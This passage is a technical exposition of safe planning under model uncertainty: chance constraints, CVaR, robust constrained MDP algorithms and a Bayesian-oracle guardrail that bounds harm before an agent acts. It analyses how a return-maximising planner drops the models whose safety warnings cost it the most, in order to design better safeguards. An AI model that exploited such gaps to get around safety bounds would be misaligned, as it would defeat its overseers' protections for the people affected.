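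Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, call the two sources of risk internal uncertainty and parameter uncertainty. They guard against parameter uncertainty and accept the average over internal uncertainty. This suits a decision-maker who adds up results over many cases, such as someone managing stocks of many kinds of supplies, because good and bad luck largely cancel. A firm with a thousand robots in identical rooms could predict its yearly number of accidents fairly well under each model, but it still wouldn't know which model was right.

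### Which models the planner drops

The cap lets the planner choose which models are in breach. A planner who maximises return will drop the models whose bounds reduce return the most per unit of weight. In the previous section, deleting the human's bound raised the return of the best mixed policy by 2.75, and deleting model 2's bound raised it by about 0.82. The human's model has a weight of only 0.05, so dropping it gains 55 per unit of weight, compared with about 2.4 for model 2.

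A bound greatly lowers the planner's return when its model predicts danger from the highest-return action. The planner therefore gains most by ignoring the models whose warnings would change its plans most. If twenty models have equal weights and ε is 0.05, the planner can ignore any one of them, and it chooses which one after comparing how much return it would lose by heeding each warning.

Lowering ε doesn't permanently protect a particular person's model if its weight can fall. In the delivery example, the human's model starts at a weight of 0.5. A constraint recomputed after each delivery permits A after seven punctual deliveries with ε at 0.05, ten with ε at 0.01, and fifteen with ε at 0.001. Each tenfold cut in ε therefore protects the human for only about five more deliveries. Setting ε to zero would protect every model with a positive weight but would also restore the visitor's veto.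 An operator who wants to protect a named person can require the bound in that person's model separately and apply the cap only to the others.

In *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, Campi and Calafiore describe an arrangement that doesn't require assigning weights to people. Several participants share an objective but disagree about the uncertain environment, and each has a chance constraint based on their own beliefs. If the person beside the robot is 90% sure that the cup is full, A fails that person's constraint at any ε below 0.9, whatever the engineers think. But the visitor's constraint can also rule out an action, so the operator must still decide who counts as a participant.

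### Percentile optimisation

A planner can also fix ε and optimise the performance level itself. For returns, this means maximising y while keeping the total weight of the models with a return of at least y at 1 − ε or more. This is percentile optimisation, and the resulting level is known in finance as the value at risk. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) studies the problem for uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions, and finds that some forms can be solved efficiently while others are highly intractable.

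One tractable case has known transition probabilities and uncertain rewards that follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by its visit frequencies, so it is Gaussian too. In models holding 95% of the weight, the return is at least its mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. By this measure, a policy with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 scores about 3.4, while one with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 scores about 6.4 and is the better choice. The penalty for spread is a convex function of the visit frequencies, so standard solvers can find the best policy.

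Meraklı and Küçükyavuz report that the problem is also tractable for uncertain transitions when each state and action has its own independent Dirichlet prior. The general problem is NP-hard. Independence is a strong assumption here, as the queue's service rate example showed.

For a finite list of models with any pattern of dependence, planners use mixed-integer programmes like those in the previous section. Steimle credits Adulyasak and colleagues with a percentile version for tasks of fixed length, and Meraklı and Küçükyavuz with one for tasks that continue indefinitely. The second version adds a variable for each model, which is 1 if the required level must hold in that model and 0 otherwise. The models marked 1 must together have a weight of at least 1 − ε.

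Randomising can help here too. An example from Meraklı and Küçükyavuz has two actions and two equally likely models, and each action has zero cost in one model and a cost of 2 per step in the other. With ε at 0.1, neither model can be dropped. Any fixed choice has a cost of 2 per step in one of the models, but tossing a coin at every step gives an average cost of 1 per step in both.

One of the paper's shortcuts for choosing models first solves each model separately to find the lowest cost that any policy could achieve there. It then selects models in order, starting with the lowest cost, until their total weight is large enough, and looks for one policy that does well in all of them. The planner therefore drops the models in which even the best policy has a high cost before it considers any common policy.

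### A blood centre in a slow disaster

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz applied the method to a blood centre supporting relief work in a long disaster such as a war or famine. Each week the centre decides how many vehicles to send to distant areas, and each vehicle brings back 20 extra packs. Weekly demand lies between 30 and 130 packs, weekly donations between 20 and 80, and shelf life on arrival between one and six weeks. Nobody knows the true rates, so they drew between 50 and 1,000 equally likely scenarios from these ranges. They minimised the upper limit that costs stay within in a chosen share of the scenarios, counting storage, waste and shortages.

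In an example with five scenarios, the policy that guards against all of them sends four vehicles when stock falls to 10 packs and three when it is between 10 and 20. If the level has to hold only in scenarios that carry 60% of the weight, the best policy sends three vehicles when there is no stock, one when there are up to 20 packs, and none otherwise. This policy can disregard two of the five scenarios, however bad the shortages in them.

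On instances with 50 or 100 scenarios, minimising the 95% level made it up to 5.3% lower than under the policy with the best average cost. On instances with 250 or 500 scenarios, the largest gain was about 3%, and sometimes the average-cost policy did better because the percentile solver ran out of time. The gains over planning with average parameters were larger, at 3.8% on average and 22.9% at most. With the best formulation, the solver finished 146 of 225 instances within an hour.

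The researchers concentrated on fixed policies, since a blood centre would struggle to justify ordering a random amount when its shelves were nearly empty. Allowing randomisation improved the level by at most 0.65% where the solver finished within the hour, though the solver guaranteed only a locally best policy. The problem has no separate limit on shortages, so savings on storage or waste can offset shortages even within the scenarios that count.

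### Enforcing the bound on sampled models

If there are too many models to list, a planner can draw some at random, with the weights as probabilities, and require the bound to hold in every model drawn. This is the scenario approach. Campi and Calafiore prove that it satisfies the chance constraint with a confidence of at least 1 − β if the number of samples N is at least

(2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2n + (2n/ε) ln(2/ε),

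where n is the number of quantities the planner has to choose. With ε at 0.01, β at 0.0001 and n at 10, the formula requires 12,459 samples. The confidence level refers to the luck of the draw, since an unrepresentative sample can produce a policy that fails too often. Extra confidence is cheap because β appears only inside a logarithm. Lowering it to one in ten billion adds fewer than 2,800 samples.

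The formula does not depend on the number of candidate models or on how the weight is spread among them. Margellos (2024), in the lecture notes *C20 Robust Optimization*, explains why a finite sample can be enough. Often only a few samples determine the solution, and removing all the others would leave it unchanged. The others then act as a test that the solution has passed. If a unique set of k samples always determines the solution, the probability that it fails on more than ε of the weight is at most

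Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

For k of 10 and the same ε and β as before, about 2,600 samples are enough.

Campi and Calafiore's proof requires the problem to be convex, meaning that any blend of two choices that satisfy a sampled constraint also satisfies it. The mixed policies for the box meet this condition. Policies that choose actions state by state generally do not when the models have different transitions. For non-convex problems, Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) calculate the guarantee after finding the solution, from the number of samples needed to reproduce it. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) give guarantees both before and after solving for a class of non-convex problems in which the uncertainty only adds a term to each constraint. A planner can also test any finished policy on fresh samples. About 49,500 are enough to estimate the weight in breach to within one percentage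 point with 99.99% confidence, by a standard inequality that Campi and Calafiore cite.

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach directly to MDPs with random parameters. It estimates the probability that a randomly drawn MDP can meet a specification. The number of samples needed does not grow with the number of states or parameters, and several thousand gave tight bounds on its benchmarks. But most MDPs may each have a safe policy without any one policy being safe in most of them. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) therefore learns a single policy and bounds the probability that it meets the specification in a newly drawn MDP.

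#### Models that never enter the sample

A model with weight w is missing from N independent draws with probability (1 − w)ᴺ. If the human's model has a weight of 0.0001, there is a 29% chance that it appears in none of the 12,459 samples. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the models in breach have little total weight. A planner who samples may never learn that the chosen policy is dangerous in the human's model.

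The planner can add the human's model to the sample by hand so that the bound is enforced there too. In a convex problem, this only narrows the set of permitted policies, and the guarantee for the randomly drawn models still applies. With several participants, the planner can draw N models from each person's beliefs and enforce the bound in all of them. For two people, Campi and Calafiore show that the constraints drawn for one can help the other. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probabilities ε₁ and ε₂ under the two people's beliefs satisfy ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂ ≤ ε, so they cannot both be as high as ε.

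*Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) mentions a less strict variant of the approach, in which the planner may violate some of the sampled constraints to improve the result. The planner then again has an incentive to drop the warnings that would worsen the result most, even when the human's model is in the sample.

### Averaging over the worst share of the weight

A chance constraint treats a harm probability of 0.051 and one of 1 as the same breach. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also depends on the size of the breach. Across models ranked from most to least harmful, it is the average harm over the worst share s of the total weight. If that share ends partway through a model's weight, only the part inside the share counts. The safety requirement is that this average be at most d.

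For location A, the worst 5% of the weight is the human's model, so the average is 0.60. The worst 10% also includes 0.05 of weight from model 2, where the harm probability is 0.02, so the average is

(0.05 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02) / 0.10 = 0.31.

| Location | Return | Average over all the weight | Worst 50% | Worst 10% | Worst 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0.043 | 0.076 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
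| B | 8 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| C | 6 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

A share of 100% gives the averaged constraint, and a share no larger than the smallest weight gives the worst case over the models. Location A meets the bound of 0.05 only if the share is at least 82.5%, B needs a share of at least 63.75%, and C meets the bound at any share. Under a chance constraint, which caps the total weight of the models in breach at ε, A passes before B. A passes once ε reaches 0.05, because the model in which it breaches the bound has so little weight, while B passes only once ε reaches 0.35.

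#### What the worst share guarantees

Suppose the average over the worst share s is at most d. If the models in breach had a total weight of s or more, the whole worst share would exceed d, and so would its average. Their total weight must therefore be less than s, so the CVaR requirement implies a chance constraint with ε = s. The reverse is not true, and A at 5% is a counterexample.

CVaR also limits the harm in each model. A model that weighs at least s could fill the worst share by itself, so its harm cannot exceed d. For a lighter model with weight wⱼ, the average over the worst share is at least wⱼhⱼ/s when costs are never negative. Hence

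hⱼ ≤ d × s / wⱼ.

With a share of 10%, the harm in the human's model can be at most 0.10, twice the bound. The averaged constraint is the case s = 1, where the limit is d/wⱼ. A chance constraint gives a model no protection once its weight is at or below ε, whereas the CVaR limit loosens gradually as the weight falls. In the delivery example, a chance constraint with ε at 5% permits A after seven punctual deliveries. The human's model also loses its protection under CVaR with a share of 5%, but only after thirteen deliveries.

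#### Computing it

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR is the smallest value, over all numbers τ, of

τ + (1/s) Σⱼ wⱼ max(hⱼ − τ, 0).

For A and a share of 10%, the best τ is 0.02, which gives 0.02 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.31, as before. When the harm in each model is a linear function of the planner's choices, as with mixed policies, the requirement can be included in a linear programme by adding τ and one variable per model. This programme needs no yes-or-no variables, so it is usually much easier to solve than one with a chance constraint. Finding one policy for models with different transitions is still difficult.

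### Recent work with beliefs over models

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) puts a CVaR limit on a simulated robot arm that slides a box into a narrow slot. The arm has 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, but its initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. The slot doesn't move, so each possible position is a candidate model. The controller represents its belief as 16 possible positions, whose weights it updates from camera images. The CVaR limit caps the average safety violation in the worst share of predicted outcomes, which combine uncertainty about the slot with random disturbances.

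With the worst share set to 5%, the arm succeeded in 82% of trials and never hit anything. With it set to 50%, the arm succeeded in 55% and hit something in 27%. Each setting had only 11 trials, so those success rates represent nine trials and six. With 16 positions, the worst 5% is just the single worst position, so the 5% setting amounts to a worst case over a small sample. A baseline labelled "chance-constrained" succeeded in 50% of trials, but it planned using only the average slot position, so it did not cap the weight of the positions in breach.

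Enwerem and colleagues prove that their exact constraint keeps a predicted run safe with at least 95% probability when the share is 5%. The controller replans every 50 milliseconds, and their bound for repeated plans adds up the risks, so it guarantees nothing after 20 plans, or one second of motion. The true risk may be much lower because the bound ignores the overlap between successive plans, but the 5% limit still applies only to each plan and not to the whole task.

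Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, use chance constraints and CVaR to decide which measurement to take before acting. They test this on setting quarantine rates in an epidemic and choosing a drug dose, with one measurement allowed in each. For the chance constraint, they keep enough sampled models to cover the required weight and enforce the limits in all of them. They select these models before optimising the decision, so the optimiser can't drop a model because meeting its constraint would worsen the objective.

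The measurement that gives the most information about the parameters is not always the most useful for the decision. In the epidemic, day 5 was the most informative day to measure, but measuring between about days 7 and 11 led to nearly the lowest costs. The pattern was similar under both kinds of constraint. For the box, checking the cup would be more useful than watching deliveries. Go and colleagues' cost figures need some caution because they leave out the cost of being unable to act. Where no decision satisfied the chance constraint, Go and colleagues filled in the average cost of the cases that had a solution.

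*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to returns, averaging over the lowest values under the learner's current beliefs about the model. All these methods still rely on the weights. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole and Zamani, 2026) removes some of that dependence by considering the least favourable starting weights on a class of MDPs. It studies regret, the return a learner loses by not knowing the best policy from the start, and sets no separate safety bound. Its upper limit on the worst share of regret comes from an existing algorithm that uses no starting weights. That algorithm's high-probability guarantee holds in every MDP in the class, so it holds for any distribution of weight among them.

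## Worst-case bounds over a set of models

Caps on weight and averages over the worst share both depend on weights that someone has to supply. A planner who distrusts the weights can instead require the bound to hold in the least favourable member of a stated set of models. For a set 𝒫, this worst-case constraint is

max C(π, P) ≤ d, taken over all models P in 𝒫,

where C(π, P) is the expected cost of policy π in model P. If 𝒫 is a finite list, the largest cost is at most d exactly when every cost is, so this is the per-model constraint in different notation. It is also the averaged constraint imposed for every possible choice of weights at once, because an average never exceeds its largest term and equals that term when one model has all the weight.

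Planners often estimate transition probabilities from data instead of starting with a list of models. To allow for error, they include every model within some distance of the estimate. This uncertainty set is continuous and has infinitely many members. An MDP with such a set is called a robust MDP.

Adding the models that lie between those listed can lower the best achievable worst-case return. In the example from Grand-Clément where the correct action depends on an unknown probability p, the agent returns to the start after each attempt and chooses again. If p is either 0 or 1, the agent can toss a coin once, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, its worst-case return is about 4.29, against 2.37 for an agent that tosses a coin every time. If the set contains every p from 0 to 1, it includes ½, where the two actions are equally good and remembering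 past outcomes doesn't help. The best worst-case return is then 2.37.

### Rectangular sets

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the transition probabilities in one state don't restrict those in any other. It is sa-rectangular if the same independence also holds between the actions within a state.

For the box, the robot makes only one decision, so the two kinds of set differ only when it chooses at random. The per-model constraint allowed a mixture of locations with a return of 7.25. An s-rectangular set keeps each model's three harm probabilities together and allows the same mixture. An sa-rectangular set takes the highest harm probability for each location across the models: 0.60 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.04 for C. The best mixture then chooses B a quarter of the time and C otherwise, for a return of 6.5.

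Planners accept this loss because rectangular sets make the worst case easy to compute. Researchers picture the worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent who picks the model. With a rectangular set, the opponent can choose separately in each state, just as the agent can. For a fixed policy, the opponent therefore faces an ordinary MDP whose "actions" are the permitted transition probabilities. The worst-case cost W(s) from state s satisfies

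W(s) = max Σₐ π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ],

where the maximum runs over the transition probabilities permitted in s alone. A planner can start from any guess for W and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ at 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to under 1% of its starting size.

Solving a similar equation gives the policy with the best worst-case return. With a closed sa-rectangular set, at least one best policy takes a fixed action in each state. With an s-rectangular set that is also convex, the best policy may have to randomise, but it doesn't need memory.

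Grand-Clément proves that this state-by-state method gives the correct answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set's convex hull (the set plus all blends of its members) is s-rectangular. For any other set, the equation still has a solution, but that solution allows for combinations of behaviour that no model in the set contains.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof that Grand-Clément adapts uses a road map on which the agent earns a reward only at home. The set of models contains every way of moving along the roads for which the probabilities of arriving at each place sum to one, as do the probabilities of leaving it. The worst model keeps the agent away from home for as long as possible. If the map has a tour that visits every other place exactly once before returning home, the worst model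 follows it. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a map has such a tour, which is a known NP-hard problem.

### One loose cable, counted twice

Suppose the robot has to carry the box through a doorway and then up a ramp, with a loose cable in one of the two places. In one model the cable is in the doorway, and in the other it is on the ramp. In either place it causes an accident with probability 0.04, and the place without the cable is safe. The route's harm probability is therefore 0.04 in both models, within the bound of 0.05.

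A rectangular set that contains both models must also contain a model with a cable in each place. The harm probability there is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0784,

so the worst-case constraint rejects the route, although neither of the original models gives a reason to. With ten places where the single cable might be, the rectangular worst case is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.34, while every original model still gives 0.04.

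The error is always on the cautious side, because the rectangular set contains all the original models and a policy that passes is therefore safe in each of them. The operator also rejects some safe policies, and tends to reject more of them on longer tasks because the opponent gets more chances to combine the worst parts of different models.

### Robust constrained Markov decision processes

A robust constrained MDP combines worst cases with a separate limit on cost. The planner maximises the lowest return in the set, subject to the highest cost in the set being at most d:

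maximise min R(π, P) subject to max C(π, P) ≤ d,

with both the minimum and the maximum taken over 𝒫.

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that the plausible model with the lowest return is usually not the one with the highest cost. This makes training harder because one simulator can't reproduce both worst cases. An earlier method ran several simulators side by side, each for one step from the current state, but it works only for a finite set of models and takes a lot of computation when there are many constraints.

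*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Each step in state X adds 1 to the agent's return, and each step in state Y adds 1 to a safety total that must reach a threshold. From X, the agent can stay or try to move to Y. The attempt fails with probability p, which is between 0.25 and 0.75. From Y, the agent always goes back to X. The worst p for return is 0.25, because the agent then leaves X most often. The worst p for safety is 0.75, because the agent then reaches Y least often. A planner who guards against both worst cases is therefore preparing for two values of p that cannot both be true.

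#### Why the Lagrangian argument can fail

Strong duality is the standard justification for solving a constrained MDP with an adjustable penalty weight λ on cost. It means that, at the right λ, the best penalized return equals the best return the constraint allows. In a single model, strong duality holds because the achievable pairs of return and cost form a convex set.

In the example, suppose p is known and the discount factor is ½. Every step counts towards exactly one of the two totals, so they sum to 2 and the achievable pairs lie on a straight line. If each total is instead evaluated at its own worst p, the line bends downward into a curve and the set of achievable pairs is no longer convex.

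Ma and colleagues set the safety threshold at 1 in their numerical illustration, but no policy in the example can guarantee a safety total above 2/9. With a threshold of 0.1, their formulas for the two totals give a best guaranteed return of 1.727, from a policy that tries to move on about 42% of its visits to X. The best weight on safety is about 2.45. At that weight, always staying and always trying to move both score 1.755, while the 42% policy scores 1.727, so a planner who maximised the weighted total would never choose it.

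The gap closes if the agent may choose its behavior at random once, at the start of a run. If it chooses to try to move at every step with probability 0.45, and otherwise to stay throughout, it guarantees a safety total of exactly 0.1 and a return of 1.755. This initial random choice makes the problem convex again, as it did for weighted returns. But on 55% of runs the agent adds nothing to the safety total. Mixed policies had the same weakness in the box example.

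Because of the gap, the usual proof that penalty-adjusting methods succeed does not apply, though as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that the methods will fail in practice.

#### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, uses no Lagrange multipliers. It builds on an earlier method, CRPO, which improves safety whenever the policy breaks a constraint and improves return otherwise. CRPO can oscillate near the constraint boundary, and it keeps no record of the best safe policy it has found.

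RRPO treats return as another requirement with its own target. In each round, it estimates the policy's worst-case return and worst-case safety totals. If a safety total falls short by more than a tolerance, the algorithm improves that total. If only the return falls short, it improves the return. If everything is within tolerance, it saves the policy and resets the return target to the level that policy achieved.

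After T rounds, the expected shortfall from the best safe policy is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the diameter of the uncertainty set. This diameter is the largest difference between the transition probabilities of any two models in the set. The proof assumes accurate estimates of the worst cases and a policy that keeps visiting every state even in its worst case.

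The tolerance on the constraints also contains the term in c, so the final policy may miss a safety threshold by an amount that grows with the size of the set, and further training will not remove the shortfall. Planners tend to choose large sets when they know little about the world, so the guarantee is weakest when they most need it. An earlier version of the paper left out the term in c, and the researchers corrected the proof after a discussion on the reviewing site OpenReview.

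Researchers trained RRPO and CRPO in a 4 × 6 grid with obstacles where moves always succeeded, then tested them where the agent could slip. CRPO learned the shortest path, which ran close to the obstacles, while RRPO learned a longer, safer one. In a second test, an underpowered car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed of 0.06. When the researchers raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO had much lower costs than CRPO. CRPO makes no allowance for model error, so these results mainly confirm that allowing for it helps.

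A harder comparison used a simulated running robot with an energy limit. The robot ran fastest under a robust method with no constraint, but it broke the limit. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, RRPO did better than a robust method that adjusted the penalty for exceeding it.

#### Mirror descent policy optimisation

Bossens and Nitanda keep the penalty weights on constraint violations but use a single opponent for return and safety together. For each policy, the opponent chooses one model and one set of weights to make the return minus the weighted violations as low as possible. If the policy breaks a constraint in any model in the set, the opponent can raise that constraint's weight without limit, and the total falls without limit too. A policy with a finite total must therefore satisfy the constraints in every model, and its total equals its worst-case return. This gives the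 planner a single simulator, in which the emphasis is on safety while the policy breaks a constraint and on return afterwards.

In each round, the algorithm first takes several steps to change the model so that the current policy does worse, then improves the policy against that model and updates the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints. Each policy update is a mirror descent step, which penalizes moving far from the previous policy.

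When the algorithm has to estimate everything from samples, its error shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/3). A leading sample-based method for constrained MDPs has the same rate but does not account for model error. This result relies on the assumption that at least one policy satisfies every constraint by some margin in every model. Bossens and Nitanda compare their result with methods that had weaker guarantees, such as reaching a point where small changes no longer help.

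In simulations, the method achieved a higher penalised return than robust versions of two established algorithms, both on average and in the worst tested conditions. Penalised return is the reward minus a penalty for violations. A policy can raise it by earning more reward or by committing fewer violations, so a high score doesn't show that the policy stayed within its limits.

#### Robust Constrained Value Iteration

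RRPO and the mirror descent method both search only for policies that depend on the current state alone. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that this restriction can exclude better policies, even with a rectangular set.

In a version of their example, a robot must complete at least one inspection per shift on average. Halfway through the shift, it randomly receives either a reward of 1 or a completed inspection, and the probability of the reward is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. At the end, the robot chooses between earning 1 and carrying out an inspection. If it remembers the earlier outcome, it can choose whichever it lacks and finish every shift with one of each. If it doesn't remember, it has to inspect at least 75% of the time to be sure of meeting the requirement, and it can guarantee an average reward of only 0.5.

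If a policy uses memory, it also matters whether the opponent can react to events. A static opponent picks one model before the run and keeps to it, while a dynamic opponent picks new transition probabilities at each step after seeing what has happened. In robust MDPs without constraints, the best worst-case return is the same against both under an sa-rectangular set. With constraints, a policy can meet the safety requirement against static opponents but not against dynamic ones. In another example with the same range of probabilities, a policy has a safety total of exactly 0.5, as required, against any static opponent but only 0.375 against a dynamic one.

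Ganguly and Ghosh adopt the dynamic opponent, the more cautious choice. Their algorithm, RCVI, adds the remaining safety requirement to the state, so the policy needs no other memory. It then works backwards from the last step. For each combination of state and remaining requirement, it solves a small linear programme to find the action probabilities that maximise worst-case reward while still meeting the requirement.

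For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, RCVI needs a number of samples that grows as S × A × H⁵/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With that many samples, it misses the requirement by at most ε, and its reward is at most ε below that of the best policy that meets the threshold on every run the opponent can cause. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists.

That assumption rules out ordinary limits on the chance of an accident. If an accident counts as 1 against a budget of 0.05, any run that contains one exceeds the budget, so the comparison policy must make accidents impossible. Every location for the box has some chance of an accident, so the theorem doesn't cover the running example. The theorem is much better suited to budgets for quantities that accumulate over a run, such as energy use or wear.

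The researchers tested RCVI on two standard problems. In River-swim, a swimmer moves between six islands, and the most rewarding island is also the most dangerous. Garnet problems have randomly generated transitions, rewards and costs. The table gives averages over 100 test runs with altered transition probabilities. The researchers compared RCVI with RRPO and three other methods: a robust form of CRPO, a robust policy gradient method (RNPG) and an earlier method with a convergence guarantee (EPIRC-PGS).

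| Method | River-swim return | River-swim cost (limit 4.5) | Garnet return | Garnet cost (limit 15) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RCVI | 5.50 | 4.41 | 21.01 | 14.96 |
| RRPO | 5.00 | 6.00 | 20.15 | 19.85 |
| RNPG | 6.05 | 8.23 | 22.95 | 23.55 |
| EPIRC-PGS | 14.11 | 9.21 | 20.54 | 22.77 |
| Robust CRPO | 12.78 | 11.55 | 31.15 | 24.12 |

Only RCVI stayed within the limits, but Ganguly and Ghosh had deliberately set them too low for the rival methods to find a safe policy. With looser limits of 7 and 30 in River-swim, all the methods were safe and earned similar returns, though RCVI learned fastest. The results support the claim that memory helps under tight limits, but they give little support to the sample bound, because the River-swim experiment drew only about 12 million samples in total. For the experiment's 1,000 steps, the formula requires about 12 quadrillion, even at an ε of 1 and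 before any constants.

### Sets that keep the models whole

The loose cable was a problem because the rectangular set combined parts of different models. In a multiple-environment MDP, the opponent must pick one model from a finite list before the run and keep it. The route past the cable then has a worst-case harm probability of 0.04, which meets the safety bound.

A planner can easily check a finished policy against such a list by evaluating it in each model in turn, but finding a good policy is much harder. Chatterjee and colleagues found a polynomial-time test for near-certain success when the number of environments is fixed, but they show that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the number can vary. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most computer scientists believe they are harder. The corresponding question for POMDPs in general is undecidable,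 meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. It is decidable for multiple-environment MDPs because they are a special kind of POMDP in which the hidden fact never changes during a run.

Grand-Clément describes several continuous sets that also link states. In an r-rectangular set, the transition probabilities for every state and action are a mix, in known proportions, of r unknown distributions called factors. One factor might describe how the robot moves on a wet floor and appear in every room in different proportions. The opponent picks each factor once, and the choice applies everywhere.

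Grand-Clément proves that, if the rewards do not depend on the next state, the worst case with this link is exactly as bad as in the sa-rectangular set obtained by dropping it. The version of a factor that does the most damage in one room also does the most damage in the others, so having to use it everywhere does not weaken the opponent. The planner can therefore use the fast methods for rectangular sets. If the rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even for a set with a single factor.

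A shared factor suits hazards that get worse together, but the cable can be in only one place. For this case, the notes include a class called "lightning does not strike twice", which Mannor, Mebel and Xu introduced in 2012. It limits the number of places where the transition probabilities may differ from the estimate. Suppose the estimate for the robot's route has no hazard and the opponent may add one cable. The planner can record in the state whether the opponent has used it yet. The ramp is safe if the cable was in the doorway, and otherwise has a hazard of at most 0.04. Working backwards then gives a worst case of 0.04 for the whole route. In this example, recording that extra information removes all the excess caution, and the planner can still work state by state.

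### Sets of probabilities in alignment theory

Some AI alignment researchers have adopted worst-case reasoning because the world is more complicated than any hypothesis an agent could hold about it. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. This lets an agent describe what it knows about part of the world and leave the rest open. For a stream of digits, the set might include every distribution in which every second digit is 0, whatever the pattern of the others. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set.

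Learning is difficult with such sets. If the agent updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule and takes a new worst case at each step, it may abandon a plan it rightly preferred at the start. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by attaching two numbers to each distribution: the probability of what has happened so far under that distribution, and the expected utility from the branches that did not happen.

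The same bookkeeping solves the cable problem when applied to harm. After the robot has passed safely through the doorway, the doorway model gives that safe passage a probability of 0.96, with no further hazard and 0.04 of harm from the branch where the robot tripped. In the ramp model, the probability of safe passage is 1, there is no past harm, and the hazard ahead is 0.04. Total harm is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.04 in the doorway model and 0 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 in the ramp model, so the worst case is still 0.04.

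An infra-Bayesian agent maximises utility, with no separate safety bound. It can also hold several infra-Bayesian hypotheses with prior weights, and it then averages their worst cases. If the human's model is a separate hypothesis with little weight, that model can lose its influence, as it can under an ordinary average.

### A model outside the set

A worst-case bound doesn't protect against models outside the set. For a set built from data, Grand-Clément shows that a policy achieves at least its worst-case return with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. If that probability is 95%, the guarantee may fail in the other 5% of cases, and it doesn't limit how far the return can then fall below the bound.

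Suppose the engineers list models 1 and 2 for the box and leave out the human's model. The highest harm probability at A is then 0.02, and the robot uses A at once. The human's model at least added 0.030 to the total under the averaged constraint, but it has no effect on the worst-case bound if it is left out of the set.

Enlarging the set by a uniform margin is a poor substitute for adding the missing model. To cover the human's figure of 0.60 at A, the engineers would have to allow harm probabilities 0.58 above their own highest estimate. The same margin would raise the worst cases to 0.66 at B and 0.59 at C, and the robot would have nowhere to put the box. Adding the human's model would raise the alarm only at A.

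Some sets can exclude the true model however large they are made. Planners often measure a model's distance from the estimate by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for any model that allows an outcome the estimate rules out. Ganguly and Ghosh note that the models in such a set therefore allow only outcomes to which the estimate gives some probability. If the robot's estimate gives an electric shock a probability of zero, every model in the set does too.

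## Worst case over plausible models only

The planner can use the evidence to choose which models go in the set, a middle course between leaving out the human's model and giving the visitor a veto. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, keeps the models that still have enough weight, and takes the worst case over those.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a committee of wise people. Their theories all fit the data equally well, and one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm gives each member an equal vote. This works when most members agree with the correct one about a danger, but if the correct member is in the minority, the others prevail and the committee may approve a harmful action. A committee that always adopts its highest estimate can't underestimate the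 danger, because the correct estimate is one of those it considers.

In practice, some models fit the data better than others, so Bengio and colleagues look for a way to take the highest estimate of harm from the plausible models only. They want an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true model, one that an operator can compute without knowing which model is true. The limit could serve as a guardrail, a check that runs before each action and rejects it if the limit is too high.

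### Independent data

Their simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two candidate models predict the same distribution, and that the true model has a weight above zero before any data arrive. Under these assumptions, the true model's weight tends to 1, so from some point onwards that model has the largest weight.

For each proposed action, the guardrail multiplies every model's weight by its harm probability and selects the model with the largest product. It then uses that model's harm probability as the limit. Let w and h be the weight and harm probability of the true model, and w′ and h′ those of the selected model. Once the true model is the heaviest,

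w × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w × h.

The first step holds because w is at least w′, and the second because the selected model has the largest product. Dividing by w gives h′ ≥ h, so the limit is at least as high as the true harm probability.

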